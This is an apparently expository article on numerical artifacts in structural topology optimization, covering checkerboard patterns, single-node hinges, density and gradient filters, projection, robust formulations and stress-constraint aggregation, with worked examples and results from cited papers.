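A symmetry argument gives the checkerboard's exact overall conductivity, $K$. In a steady two-dimensional flow, rotating the heat flux and the temperature gradient by 90 degrees at every point gives another valid flow, in which the two swap roles. Each local conductivity $k$ becomes $1/k$, and $K$ becomes $1/K$. The checkerboard of 1 and 0.001 therefore becomes one of 1 and 1,000, which is the original pattern with its colours exchanged and every value multiplied by 1,000. Its overall conductivity is therefore also $1000K$, so $1/K=1000K$ and $K=0.0316$, the geometric mean of the two conductivities. The four-node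 model overstates $K$ by a factor of about 16.

The table compares several ways of using the same amount of material. The composite in the third row is at the Hashin–Shtrikman limit for conductivity.

| Half solid, half void | Conductivity left to right | Conductivity up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey at $p=3$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Solid stripes from left to right | 0.5005 | 0.002 |
| Best composite that conducts equally both ways | 0.334 | 0.334 |
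| Checkerboard, exact | 0.0316 | 0.0316 |
| Checkerboard, four-node elements | 0.5005 | 0.5005 |

No real arrangement could match the last row. No mixture can conduct more than the average in one direction, and stripes reach that limit only by blocking heat in the other. Wherever heat has to flow in two directions, the checkerboard's computed score is better than any other arrangement's, although its true conductivity is the lowest in the table except for that of crosswise stripes.

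Penalizing grey material also increased the advantage of checkerboards over grey. At $p=1$, uniform grey would score about 0.5, the same as the checkerboard. At $p=3$, it scores a quarter of that. Homogenization does not remove the checkerboard's advantage, because even the best real composite scores below the checkerboard's 0.5005. Sigmund and Petersson report checkerboards with both penalization and homogenization.

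### Better elements and their limit

An eight-node element has an extra node in the middle of each side, so the computed temperature can bend along an edge. In the heat example, symmetry leaves a single unknown, the amount by which the temperatures at the midpoints of the vertical edges depart from the steady fall. Choosing it to minimize the energy gives

$$K=\frac12\left[(1+\gamma)-\frac{5}{11}\,\frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{1+\gamma}\right],$$

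where $\gamma=0.001$ is the conductivity of the white squares. The result is 0.274. A nine-node element gives the same value, and dividing each square into four ordinary elements changes the 5/11 to 3/8 and gives 0.314. The model is about twice as good as before and still overstates the conductivity eight to ten times.

The best real composite scores 0.334, which now beats the checkerboard's 0.274, so eight-node elements should prevent checkerboards when used with homogenization. They did in the deep beam that Jog and colleagues optimized. Under SIMP, uniform grey scores $0.5^p$, which beats the checkerboard only if $p$ is below 1.87. Díaz and Sigmund found a similar limit in elasticity. Sigmund and Petersson report that in one of Díaz and Sigmund's examples, eight- or nine-node elements prevented checkerboards only for $p$ below 2.29.

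Both limits lie below 3, the power a sheet needs for grey to correspond to a real material. An engineer who sets $p$ high enough to remove grey therefore can't count on better elements to remove checkerboards. These elements also take much more computing time, which mattered a great deal in the 1990s.

Other repairs target the pattern instead of improving accuracy. *HoneyTop90* (2022) uses hexagonal elements, which cannot touch at a corner without sharing an edge. On a beam with half the space filled, $p=3$ and no filter, square elements produced checkerboards on both meshes tried, while hexagons produced none. In *Effects of planar element formulation and numerical integration order on checkerboard material layouts*, Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009) tested four-node elements whose corners can also rotate. The checkerboard was exactly as stiff with these elements as with ordinary ones,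 even though the new elements derive from an eight-node element. Changing the points where the program samples a quadratic element to calculate its stiffness did reduce the error. From 1994, many programs used a filter.

The worst response to a checkerboard is to smooth the picture. Sigmund and Petersson warn that many commercial programs did this automatically, which hides the pattern without correcting the calculation. A checkerboard can also go unnoticed without smoothing. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) describes a method that optimizes all the stiffness components of each element directly. This leaves no single density to plot, and the way the result is drawn may hide the checkerboard.

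### Why the error always favours the design

Checkerboards are an extreme case of a more general problem. *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (Pimanov and Oseledets, 2017) starts from a classical result about the direction of finite element error.

For a temperature field $v$, let $\ell(v)$ be the heat source times $v$, summed over the plate. For two fields $u$ and $v$, let $a(u,v)$ be the conductivity times the product of their gradients, also summed over the plate. The true temperature $u$ satisfies $a(u,v)=\ell(v)$ for every field $v$ that meets the boundary conditions. The computed temperature $u_h$ satisfies the same equation, but only for fields that the mesh can represent. The goal is to minimize the thermal compliance $\ell(u)$, but the program calculates $\ell(u_h)$ instead.

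The energy of the error expands to

$$a(u-u_h,\,u-u_h)=a(u,u)-2a(u,u_h)+a(u_h,u_h).$$

The first term equals $\ell(u)$, by the true equation with $v=u$. Putting $v=u_h$ in the true equation gives $a(u,u_h)=\ell(u_h)$, and putting it in the computed equation gives $a(u_h,u_h)=\ell(u_h)$. So the right-hand side is $\ell(u)-\ell(u_h)$, and

$$\underbrace{\ell(u)}_{\text{true compliance}}=\underbrace{\ell(u_h)}_{\text{computed compliance}}+\underbrace{a(u-u_h,\,u-u_h)}_{\text{squared energy error}}.$$

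The last term can't be negative, so the computed compliance is never higher than the true one. If one unit of heat flows through the checkerboard above, the true compliance per unit area is 31.6, but the four-node value is 2.0, an error of 29.6.

A search tends to pick overrated designs even when the errors have random signs, and here the errors always make designs look better than they are. The optimizer minimizes the computed value, which is the true value minus the error, so increasing the error by one unit helps as much as improving the design by one unit. Pimanov and Oseledets call the results "false minima".

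The same identity holds for the compliance of elastic structures and for other linear problems in which the objective is the work of the applied loads. If the engineer minimizes something else, such as the movement of a point that carries no load, the identity need not hold and the error can have either sign.

### Adding the error to the objective

If the program knew the error term, it could add it back and minimize the true compliance. It doesn't, but it can estimate it from the computed solution. In an exact solution, the heat that leaves one element enters the next. Pimanov and Oseledets measure how badly each edge violates this, square the mismatches, weight them by element size and conductivity, and add them up to get an estimate $E$. In a four-node checkerboard the mismatch is almost total at every vertical edge. The new objective is

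$$\ell(u_h)+C\,E,$$

where the constant $C$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They prove that this sum is an upper bound on the true compliance if $C$ is large enough and the conductivity near each node has only one local peak. In a design of solid and void, the second condition means that no two solid elements touch only at a corner. The guarantee therefore does not cover checkerboards, which prompted the method, even though the optimizer could produce them during the search.

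In their experiments it mostly didn't stay there. The test problem was an evenly heated square plate with part of its edge held cold, the good conductor filling 40% of the area, and a penalization power of 4. Checkerboards disappeared at some value of $C$ below 0.1. From about 0.6 upwards the finished designs had no corner contacts at all, so they met the condition of the proof even though the optimization didn't impose it. Pimanov and Oseledets call this surprising and have no theoretical explanation for it.

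They optimized the plate on a grid of 64 by 64 design squares with several methods, then recomputed each finished design on a mesh eight times finer in each direction. Thermal compliance is in units of $10^{-5}$:

| Model used in the search | Compliance on the 64 × 64 mesh | Compliance on the 512 × 512 mesh | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node elements | 4.57 | 5.25 | 15% |
| Four small elements per design square | 4.46 | 4.80 | 8% |
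| Nine-node elements | 4.72 | 5.03 | 7% |
| Four-node elements with error penalty, $C=1.2$ | 4.63 | 4.76 | 3% |

The plain four-node design appears better than the penalized one on the coarse mesh but is 10% worse on the fine mesh. Even on the fine mesh, its estimated error is 23% of its compliance, so its true compliance is probably higher still. The estimated error for the penalized design is under 1%. A wide filter gave a design almost as reliable, with a compliance of 6.45.

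The first two rows also show that the plain search found only a local minimum. It minimized compliance on the coarse mesh, but the design from the finer model has lower compliance on that same mesh.

The table makes the penalty look a little better than it is, because Pimanov and Oseledets chose $C=1.2$ after seeing how the results on this problem varied with $C$. Small changes in $C$ can also lead the search to a different local minimum. They suggest a value of about 1 for this problem, and checkerboards and corner contacts vanished at similar values of $C$ on the grids they tried. Computing the gradient of the error term requires solving a second set of equations on each pass, which nearly doubles the computing time. They tested only heat flow in a flat plate, and left open whether the method would help in three dimensions.

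The error penalty also leaves the problem ill-posed. When Pimanov and Oseledets refined the grid of design squares along with the mesh, the layout kept changing, although the compliance stopped improving at about 3.75 once there were more than 160 squares to a side. Limiting fine detail can address both the ill-posedness and the checkerboards. According to *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem*, a suitable limit prevents checkerboards from surviving as the mesh becomes finer. Sigmund and Petersson note that they may still be visible on a coarse mesh.

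## 1994 to 2011: filters, minimum sizes and false hinges

Sigmund and Petersson used SIMP to optimize the same beam on a mesh of 600 elements and a mesh of 5,400. The finer mesh produced a different, much more detailed structure, although engineers refine a mesh to calculate the same beam more accurately and draw its edges more smoothly. This mesh dependence follows from the lack of a best design, which Cheng and Olhoff had found in plates. To remove it, the limit on fine detail has to be a length in the part itself, such as two millimetres, rather than a number of elements.

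### Averaging the gradients

Sigmund's doctoral thesis of 1994 borrowed a remedy from image processing. On each pass, the program replaced an element's gradient with a weighted average over that element and its eight neighbours. This removed checkerboards, but the neighbourhood shrank along with the mesh, so the layout could still change. An extended version, which later papers usually credit to Sigmund (1997), in *On the Design of Compliant Mechanisms Using Topology Optimization*, averages over a fixed distance $r$:

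$$\widehat{\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_k}}=\frac{1}{x_k\sum_i H_i}\sum_i H_i\,x_i\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i},\qquad H_i=\max\big(0,\;r-\mathrm{dist}(k,i)\big).$$

The weight $H_i$ falls steadily to zero at distance $r$. For compliance, $x_i\,\partial c/\partial x_i$ is $-p$ times element $i$'s share of the compliance. The rule therefore averages the shares of nearby elements and divides by the density of the element in question.

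This filter removes checkerboards. Suppose $r$ is 1.5 element widths, so that an element gives itself a weight of 1.5, each neighbour across an edge 0.5 and each neighbour across a corner 0.09. Suppose also that black squares have density 1, white squares have density 0.001, and the model computes the same strain in every square. With $p=3$, the unfiltered gradient makes extra material a million times more valuable in a black square than in a white one, so the pattern persists. Filtering makes the averages for black and white squares nearly equal, because a white square's closest neighbours are all black. The program then divides the white square's average by its density of 0.001, which makes extra material over a thousand times more valuable there than in a black square, so the white squares fill in.

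The filter changes only the gradient. The stated objective is still the ordinary compliance, and the search no longer quite minimizes it. In the hanging strip with $p=1$, the compliance was $4/x_1+1/x_2$ and the densities had to add up to 1.5. Suppose the filter gives each half of the strip a weight of 3/4 and its neighbour 1/4. The search stops when the two filtered gradients agree:

$$\frac{1}{x_1}\left(\frac34\cdot\frac{4}{x_1}+\frac14\cdot\frac{1}{x_2}\right)=\frac{1}{x_2}\left(\frac14\cdot\frac{4}{x_1}+\frac34\cdot\frac{1}{x_2}\right).$$

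The solution is $x_1=0.914$ and $x_2=0.586$, with a compliance of 6.08. The best design, with densities of 1 and 0.5, has a compliance of 6.00.

In general, the filtered search does not minimize some other, unstated objective. For any smooth function, the rate at which the first gradient changes with $x_2$ must equal the rate at which the second changes with $x_1$. Here those rates are $1/(4x_1x_2^2)$ and $1/(x_1^2x_2)$, which usually differ, so no function has these gradients.

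Sigmund and Petersson had complained about heuristic rules that give pleasing pictures without solving any known problem, and they included Sigmund's own filter among them. They called it "purely heuristic" and noted that nobody had proved that the filtered problem has a solution. The filter was still better than smoothing the finished image. They also had some evidence for it, because its designs closely resembled those produced by limiting the slope of the density, a method for which they had such a proof. The slope limit was too slow for practical use because it adds as many as two constraints per element.

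The main alternative to filtering was perimeter control, which caps the total length of all the edges in the design. Luigi Ambrosio and Giuseppe Buttazzo had proved in 1993 that a best design exists under such a cap. But the cap applies to the structure as a whole, so the optimizer can still make a very thin bar in one place if it saves edge length elsewhere. The right cap for a new problem is also hard to guess, and if it is too low there may be no solution. A filter radius is easier to choose because it roughly sets the minimum bar width.

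Perimeter control also had its own evaluation error. On a square mesh, a sloping edge is a staircase, and the program adds up the steps. An edge at 45 degrees therefore counts as 1.41 times its true length, which favours members parallel to the mesh lines. Making the mesh finer doesn't help, because the smaller steps add up to the same total.

### Averaging the densities

A density filter averages the design instead of the gradient. The program computes

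$$\tilde x_k=\frac{\sum_i H_i\,x_i}{\sum_i H_i}$$

for elements of equal size, and makes the stiffness proportional to $\tilde x_k^{\,p}$. The averaging is now part of the stated problem, and the gradient follows from it by the ordinary chain rule. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, proved that this problem has at least one solution.

With the filter, the optimizer gains nothing by making very fine detail ever finer. Alternate stripes of solid and void, each far narrower than the filter radius, average out to a density of one half. At $p=3$ the program gives them one eighth of the solid stiffness, although real stripes pulled along their length would have one half. Bourdin's proof makes this argument precise by considering a sequence of designs whose compliance approaches the lowest possible value. The raw densities may keep oscillating and converge only on average, but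 the filtered densities converge at every point. The stiffness therefore converges too, and the limit is itself a permitted design. Bourdin also proved that the computed designs approach a solution as the mesh becomes finer, provided the filter radius stays fixed.

In the hanging strip, the density filter gives raw densities of 1 and 0.5 and filtered densities of 0.875 and 0.625, with a compliance of 6.17. That compliance is higher than the gradient filter's 6.08, but it is the true minimum of the stated score.

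In *Filters*, a later summary on a research website, Bourdin says the gradients of the new problem are exactly those of the 1997 method. The 2001 paper reports only some similarities, and the strip supports that weaker claim. At raw densities of 1 and 0.5, the density filter's gradient favours moving material to the upper half, while the 1997 rule favours moving it to the lower half.

Bourdin tested the method on half of a beam, with $p=3$, half the space filled and a filter radius set as a fraction of the half-beam's length.

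| Mesh | Compliance, radius 0.015 | Compliance, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 20 | 223.4 | 309.1 |
| 90 × 30 | 232.3 | 283.5 |
| 105 × 35 | 229.2 | |
| 150 × 50 | 232.5 | 281.7 |
| 195 × 65 | 224.5 | |

On the coarsest mesh, the small filter covers less than one element, so it has no effect and the design has checkerboards. Bourdin dismisses this design's low compliance as artificial. On finer meshes the checkerboards disappear and the layout stays the same, though the compliance still varies by 3 or 4%. The large filter raises compliance by 21% on the 150 × 50 mesh. Some of that increase must come from the wide, soft edges that the averaging creates, which a real component would not have.

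Those edges make it unclear which design to build. The raw densities are almost purely solid or void, but the program calculates stiffness from the blurred ones. Bourdin admits that the mechanical meaning of the result is not entirely clear. An engineer who builds from the raw densities gets a part whose stiffness the program never calculated.

Bourdin's 2001 proof also left two gaps. Compliance problems usually have several local minima, and the proof doesn't identify which one a series of computed designs will approach. It also guarantees only that the raw densities settle on average. A pattern that alternates between solid and void in ever smaller squares does this too, so the proof can't rule out a permanent checkerboard. Ioannis Papadopoulos's *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* addresses both gaps by proving that every isolated minimum, meaning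 one with no other minimum arbitrarily close to it, has a series of computed designs that approaches it in a stronger sense, which rules out a permanent checkerboard.

This does not guarantee that an optimizer will find the right series. It is not known whether minima are isolated, although they seem to be in practical examples. The proofs also do not cover the gradient filter used in the short teaching program that many engineers learned from.

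### Hinges with no width

Compliant mechanisms are devices that move by bending, such as one-piece grippers and tiny actuators etched from silicon. The usual test problem is the force inverter, in which an actuator pushes on one side of the design space and a point on the opposite side should move in the reverse direction. The score is how far this point moves against a spring that represents the workpiece. Bending anywhere in the mechanism absorbs work that could have moved the output, so the ideal joint would carry force and turn freely.

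The finite element model allows such a joint. Two solid elements that touch only at a corner share one node, so they move together there and force passes between them. But a node has a position and no angle, so nothing in the equations resists one element turning relative to the other. Kumar (2023) points out in *SoRoTop*, a guide to designing soft robots, that a real flexible hinge always has some resistance to turning.

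For a real hinge, take a neck of width $t$ and length $l$, in a sheet of unit thickness whose material has elastic modulus $E$. Its stiffnesses are

$$\text{in tension: } \frac{Et}{l},\qquad\qquad \text{in turning: } \frac{Et^3}{12\,l}.$$

Halving the width of a neck cuts its turning stiffness to an eighth, which is what the mechanism needs, but also halves its stiffness in tension. A neck of zero width would have no stiffness of either kind, but the model's corner joint turns just as freely while being nearly as stiff in tension as solid material.

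A finer mesh corrects this error very slowly. In theory, a force acting through a single point of a flat elastic sheet moves that point infinitely far. In the model, the movement grows with the logarithm of the number of elements across the part, so each halving of the element size adds the same small amount of movement. The checkerboard, which consists of many corner joints, produces the same kind of evaluation error.

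In *Manufacturing tolerant topology optimization* (2009), Sigmund optimized an inverter with three filters on a mesh of 100 by 50 elements. One, called a close filter, fills in small holes and leaves a sharp design. The last two rows of the table come from the robust method that the paper introduced.

| Method | Output movement | Joints |
|---|---|---|
| Close filter | 2.55 | sharp single-node hinges |
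| Gradient filter | 2.25 | blurred single-node hinges |
| Density filter | 2.13 | thin grey hinges |
| Robust method, same radius | 1.69 | no single-node hinges |
| Robust method, half the radius | 2.12 | no single-node hinges |

Of the designs produced with the different filters, the one with the sharpest false hinges scores best. Sigmund made the problem hard on purpose by choosing springs that would cause an unfiltered inverter to develop such hinges. A stiffer output spring would give more solid joints and less movement.

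The density filter does not remove the hinge. If the raw design consists of two solid quarters of the plane that meet only at a point, any circle centred on that point is half solid and half void, so the filtered density there is one half, whatever the filter radius. The filter therefore turns a contact of no width into a grey bridge. In a stiff beam, the optimizer avoids grey material because it is soft for its weight. Softness is useful in a hinge, so the penalty that normally removes grey has little effect here.

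After the optimization, engineers usually replaced each of these joints by hand with a slender strip. Lazarov, Wang and Sigmund (2016) warn in *Length scale and manufacturability in density-based topology optimization* that such changes can completely destroy a design's optimality.

### Projection

A filter always leaves a grey border between solid and void. In 2004, James Guest, Jean Prévost and Ted Belytschko proposed removing it with a step called projection, which turns every filtered density above zero into solid material. Any element with a raw density above zero then makes the disc around it solid, so no solid part can be narrower than the disc. This rule sets no minimum size for holes, but a reversed version can.

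Many later programs use a threshold $\eta$ between 0 and 1 instead:

$$\bar x=\frac{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\big(\beta(\tilde x-\eta)\big)}{\tanh(\beta\eta)+\tanh\big(\beta(1-\eta)\big)}.$$

Projection moves densities above $\eta$ towards 1 and those below it towards 0, more strongly as the steepness $\beta$ increases. With $\eta=0.5$, a filtered density of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at $\beta=8$ and 0.998 at $\beta=32$. Programs raise $\beta$ gradually because a perfect step has no useful gradient. Romano (2026) still describes projection as central to density-based topology optimization.

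Thresholding removes the guarantee of a minimum size. A filtered density changes gradually, but it can rise just above the usual threshold of 0.5 along a line and fall below it on both sides, and projection then produces a solid bar as thin as the mesh allows. Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund (2011), in *On projection methods, convergence and robust formulations in topology optimization*, showed that simple projection does not ensure that local details converge as the mesh becomes finer. The filtered density at a corner hinge is 0.5, the same as the threshold.

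### Optimizing the worst of several versions

The method that removed the hinges was first developed to address a manufacturing problem. Sigmund shows a light-guiding device made with an out-of-focus electron beam. Every hole came out too large and the fine features merged, so nobody tested it. Etching and milling can also make every part of a structure slightly too thin or too thick.

Sigmund's robust formulation builds these errors into the score. From each design $x$ the program makes a thinned version $x^{\text{thin}}$, which loses a layer of material along every edge, and a thickened version $x^{\text{thick}}$, which gains one. It analyses all three and optimizes the worst:

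$$\min_x\;\max\Big(f(x^{\text{thin}}),\;f(x),\;f(x^{\text{thick}})\Big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad V(x)\le V^*.$$

For the inverter, $f$ is the output movement, which is negative in the intended direction. A single-node hinge now scores very badly, because thinning cuts through it and disconnects the mechanism.

The first attempt produced a new artifact, grey patches in the nominal design that looked like checkerboards. The thinned and thickened versions both moved the output by 2.00, while the nominal one moved it by 2.19. Only the worst versions counted, so the nominal design performed better than it needed to. The patches disappeared in the thinned version and became solid in the thickened one, which gained stiff material without harming the thinned version. The volume limit applied only to the nominal design, which filled 30% of the space as required, but the thickened version filled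 52%.

Sigmund also considered limiting the thickened volume, but thought the right limit would be hard to choose. Minimizing the sum of the three scores instead of the worst one gave an inverter whose thickened version moved the output by only 1.01. He finally dropped the thickened version and optimized the worse of the nominal and thinned versions. Both then moved the output by 1.69, and the single-node hinges were gone.

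That protection covers only the errors included in the formula. The optimizer had not had to allow for thickening, and when Sigmund thickened this inverter, its movement fell to 0.73. The paper therefore recommends manufacturing a design halfway between the nominal and thinned ones, which leaves some margin in both directions. A gripper made this way closed by 0.94 as drawn, 0.86 when too thin and 0.75 when too thick. An ordinary gripper with a gradient filter reached 0.97, but that figure depends partly on false hinges, so comparing the two overstates how much movement is lost by making the design robust.

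The filter's radius must also be large enough. Sigmund found that bending spreads along the bars only when the filter's diameter is about equal to their thickness. With a smaller filter, the joints are real but still narrow, which concentrates stress. Kumar uses the robust formulation for soft robots and adds a limit on strain energy so the mechanism can withstand its load. Too large a radius can make the thinned version disappear. Sigmund regards this as useful information because it means the engineer has allowed too little material, has chosen too wide a filter or needs a better manufacturing process.

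The 2011 version by Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund makes all three designs by applying three thresholds to one filtered field. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, only places with a filtered density above 0.7 stay solid, which thins every bar and cuts the half-dense bridge of a corner hinge. Programs based on this version limit the volume of the thickened design and regularly adjust the limit until the nominal design has the right volume. This deals with Sigmund's difficulty in choosing a limit and removes the free material that the grey patches had provided.

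The formulation gives both bars and holes a minimum size, but the sizes printed in 2011 were wrong. Wang, Lazarov and Sigmund's *Correction* (2022) halved one guaranteed minimum bar width, from 0.092 to 0.046 of a reference length, and corrected the labels on three graphs.

A limit on maximum size can cause new artifacts. In *Imposing minimum and maximum member size, minimum cavity size* (2020), Fernández, Yang and colleagues combined such a limit with the robust formulation to prevent very thick parts. Some of the resulting designs satisfied the limit with many small round cavities in thick regions, but these cavities are difficult to manufacture. The researchers then added a constraint on the gap between neighbouring bars.

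### A test with millions of elements

Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro (2026), in *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision*, tested the robust formulation by optimizing three-dimensional force inverters with and without it, on a coarse mesh of 221,000 elements and a fine one of 4.2 million. They then thinned the finished designs by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.70. Before the runs, they predicted that the ordinary inverter would lose more than half of its output and the robust one less than half.

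| Mesh | Output lost, ordinary inverter | Output lost, robust inverter |
|---|---|---|
| 221,000 elements | 24% | 0.5% |
| 4.2 million elements | 98% | 1.7% |
| 33.5 million elements | 99.6% | 2.0% |

The prediction held on the fine mesh but failed on the coarse one, where the ordinary inverter lost less than predicted. That inverter was still close to failing, since it lost more than half at a threshold of 0.74. An engineer who tested only the coarse design at 0.70 could have concluded that its hinges were reasonably safe.

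The robust inverter's small losses at 0.70 are expected, because 0.70 was one of the three thresholds in its score. Thresholds beyond that range are a better test, and up to 0.80 the inverter kept at least 89% of its output on both meshes in the original plan.

Two details weaken the test a little. The published results come from a second round of runs, done after Pedrini and colleagues had seen the first round's results and corrected a rounding problem, though they kept the same predictions. The largest mesh was also added later, and with the program's standard settings, neither inverter formed a working mechanism on it. Both did so only after a constant in the optimizer was divided by about 152. The robust inverter also took more computing, because each pass has to analyse three designs instead of one. On the largest mesh, the ordinary inverter took 125 minutes and the robust one took 309.

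Pedrini and colleagues used a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, to measure how much stiffness a robust design loses. Thinning a structure always makes it less stiff, so the thinned version is the worst of the three and the program can analyse that one alone. As drawn, the robust cantilever had 6.3% more compliance than the ordinary one on the fine mesh and 9.0% more on the coarse mesh. When both were thinned to a threshold of 0.75, the robust cantilever had 31% less compliance than the ordinary one on the fine mesh but only 5% less on the coarse mesh.

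They also checked for thin members by deleting every part of the structure too narrow to hold a ball with a radius of two elements. On the coarse mesh, this removed 27.9% of the ordinary cantilever and 8.6% of the robust one. On the fine mesh, it removed just under 1% of each, because the ball was tiny compared with the bars. Increasing the radius to five elements, which made the ball about the same physical size as on the coarse mesh, removed 17.7% and 7.8%.

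## From 1996: stress limits and vibration

Filters and robust formulations control how thin a bar can be, but not the stress in it. Metal yields or cracks where the stress is highest. Compliance is a total over the whole part, so one small overloaded spot hardly changes it. For a bar under a steady pull, halving the width over 1% of its length doubles the stress there but raises the compliance by only 1%.

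The usual test part is the L-bracket, which hangs from its top edge and carries a load at the end of its horizontal arm. Stress concentrates at the sharp inner corner of the L. In elastic theory, the stress at a small distance $r$ from this corner scales as $r^{-0.46}$, so it grows without limit as $r$ approaches zero. The energy stored within that distance, which is the corner's share of the compliance, scales as $r^{1.09}$ and shrinks to zero. Each halving of the element size therefore raises the computed peak stress by about 37%, while the compliance converges. Avoiding the corner does almost nothing to reduce compliance, and an optimizer that minimizes compliance places material right up against it.

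Strength was an omitted requirement, and the obvious fix is to add it as a constraint. The program computes the von Mises stress in every element and keeps it below a limit. This stress is a single number that combines the stresses in all directions, and engineers use it to predict when metal will yield. R. J. Yang and C. J. Chen published an early method of this kind for continuous bodies in 1996. The constraint caused several new problems.

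### Stress in a grey element

The engineer must first define the stress in a half-dense element. The simplest choice is the average stress, which is the force divided by the element's full width. In a strip under a fixed pull, this average is the same at every density, so a program that minimizes material under a limit on average stress can reduce the density to almost nothing without exceeding the limit. Verbart (2015), in *Topology Optimization with Stress Constraints*, explains that this happens in general, because multiplying every density by the same factor leaves the average stresses unchanged. The result is usually a design with no material.

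Pierre Duysinx and Bendsøe proposed a better definition in 1998. They treated a grey element as a porous material and limited the stress in its solid part, calculated as the solid's stiffness times the strain. A less dense element stretches more, so this stress rises as material disappears. With $p=3$, the calculated stress in a half-dense strip is eight times the average, although real layers pulled along their length would have only twice the average.

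### How a correct limit can block the best design

The second problem is older than the density method. In 1968, G. Sved and Z. Ginos found a three-bar truss whose best design had only two bars, but a gradient search could not remove the third bar because of its stress limit. Verbart, Langelaar and van Keulen (2017) use a smaller example with the same difficulty in *A unified aggregation and relaxation approach for stress-constrained topology optimization*.

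Two bars lie end to end between two walls, and a load of 1 pushes the joint between them along their common line. It stretches the first bar, which is 0.6 long, and squeezes the second, which is 0.4 long and made of a material twice as heavy. The elastic modulus and the stress limit are both 1. For cross-sectional areas $A_1$ and $A_2$, the mass and the sizes of the two stresses are

$$m=0.6A_1+0.8A_2,\qquad \sigma_1=\frac{0.4}{0.4A_1+0.6A_2},\qquad \sigma_2=\frac{0.6}{0.4A_1+0.6A_2}.$$

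The lightest safe design is the first bar alone, with $A_1=1$ and a mass of 0.6. A standard gradient search ends at the second bar alone, with $A_2=1$ and a mass of 0.8.

This is because stress depends on how far a bar stretches or shortens, not on how thick it is. When the first bar carries the whole load at its limit, the joint moves by 0.6. A second bar of any thickness would have to shorten by 0.6 over a length of 0.4, so its stress would be 1.5. The limit therefore rules out even a very thin second bar, but it no longer applies once the bar is removed. To keep both bars within the limit while shrinking the second, the program has to thicken the first towards 1.5, which raises the mass to 0.9. It could thin the first bar back to 1 only after deleting the second.

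Engineers call such a design a singular optimum. Kirsch, in *On singular topologies in optimum structural design*, found that singular optima result mainly from the nature of stress constraints. Evgrafov and Patriksson (2005), in *On the convergence of stationary sequences in topology optimization*, report that giving every bar in a truss a small minimum size and lowering that minimum towards zero works when minimizing compliance, but leads to wrong results with stress limits.

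In the two-bar truss, the objective, the limit and the computed stresses are all correct. Only the search fails, because no series of small improvements leads to the best design. A density model also has an evaluation error, because the program treats empty space as very soft material and computes a stress for it, although real empty space has none.

### Relaxing the limit

Cheng and Guo's remedy of 1997 opens a route by letting thin bars break the limit slightly. It multiplies each bar's violation by the bar's area and tolerates a small amount $\varepsilon$. With a largest permitted area of 2, the rule for the truss is

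$$\frac{A_j}{2}\,(\sigma_j-1)\le\varepsilon.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best relaxed design has areas of 0.922 and 0.038. Its mass of 0.584 is less than the true minimum because both bars exceed the stress limit, the first by 2% and the second by 53%. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this design approaches the single bar with a mass of 0.6.

A search that has already settled on the heavy design can leave it only if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1/18, or about 0.056. The mass then falls all the way along the edge of the relaxed limit to the light design. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the mass has to rise first, so the search stays where it is. It therefore makes sense to start with a large tolerance and reduce it gradually. *Stress-constrained continuum topology optimization* (2016) says Duysinx did this when he extended the method to continuous bodies in 1998, in papers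 with Bendsøe and with Sigmund.

Tightening the relaxation gradually doesn't guarantee finding the best design. Mathias Stolpe and Krister Svanberg showed in 2001 that the best relaxed design can change abruptly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even when $\varepsilon$ is already tiny. Evgrafov and Patriksson point out that the method can miss the best design even in problems with only two design variables.

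Many programs now use a variant that Matteo Bruggi proposed in 2008, which multiplies the stress by a small power of the density, often the square root. With the square root, the stress in a solid element is unchanged, and the stress in an element of density 0.01 is reduced to a tenth. Mirzendehdel and Suresh suggest the square root for stress minimization in *STORX*. *Elastoplastic inherent strain-based topology optimization for residual stress reduction* (2026) applies the same idea to the stresses that 3D printing leaves in metal. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) uses a version of Cheng and Guo's rule.

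Relaxation also reopens the loophole that the average stress had. *Stress-constrained topology optimization of lattice-like structures using component-wise reduced order models* (2022) notes that a relaxed problem of this kind has a trivial solution with zero density everywhere. The optimizer doesn't reach it in practice because, as the whole structure thins, its relaxed stress first climbs steeply and drops to zero only when the densities are almost zero. A gradual search stops thinning the structure long before that, so the engineer relies on a weakness of the search to avoid the trivial solution.

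Some researchers also judge their finished designs by the relaxed stress. Verbart objects that this alters the physics instead of just making the search easier. For example, an L-bracket in the 2017 paper appeared to be comfortably within its stress limit of 1, with a highest relaxed stress of 0.851, but its highest unrelaxed stress was 1.165. The two figures imply that the peak is in an element of roughly half density, where the square root lowers the stress by almost 30%. Such elements lie along the blurred edges of bars, where a bracket is also most likely to crack.

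### Merging thousands of limits

Each stress limit needs its own gradient, and each gradient costs one more solution of the structure's equations. An L-bracket of 6,400 elements would need up to 6,400 extra solutions on every pass. Programs therefore merge the limits into one number that approximates the highest stress, commonly the P-norm:

$$\sigma_{PN}=\Big(\sum_{e=1}^{N}\sigma_e^{P}\Big)^{1/P}.$$

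A large power $P$ makes the highest stresses dominate the sum. Some programs divide the sum by the number of elements $N$ before taking the root, which gives the P-mean. The true maximum always lies between the two. For $P=10$ and 1,000 elements they differ by a factor of $1000^{1/10}$, or 1.995. With a stress limit of 1, the results are:

| Stress in the 1,000 elements | True maximum | P-norm | P-mean |
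|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| One at 1.9, the rest at 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| One at 1.9, the rest at 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

The first design fails under the P-norm even though every element is exactly at its limit, so an engineer who relies on the P-norm builds a needlessly heavy part. The other two designs pass under the P-mean, although one element in each carries almost twice the permitted stress. The P-mean's evaluation error therefore favours the local peaks that the limit was supposed to prevent.

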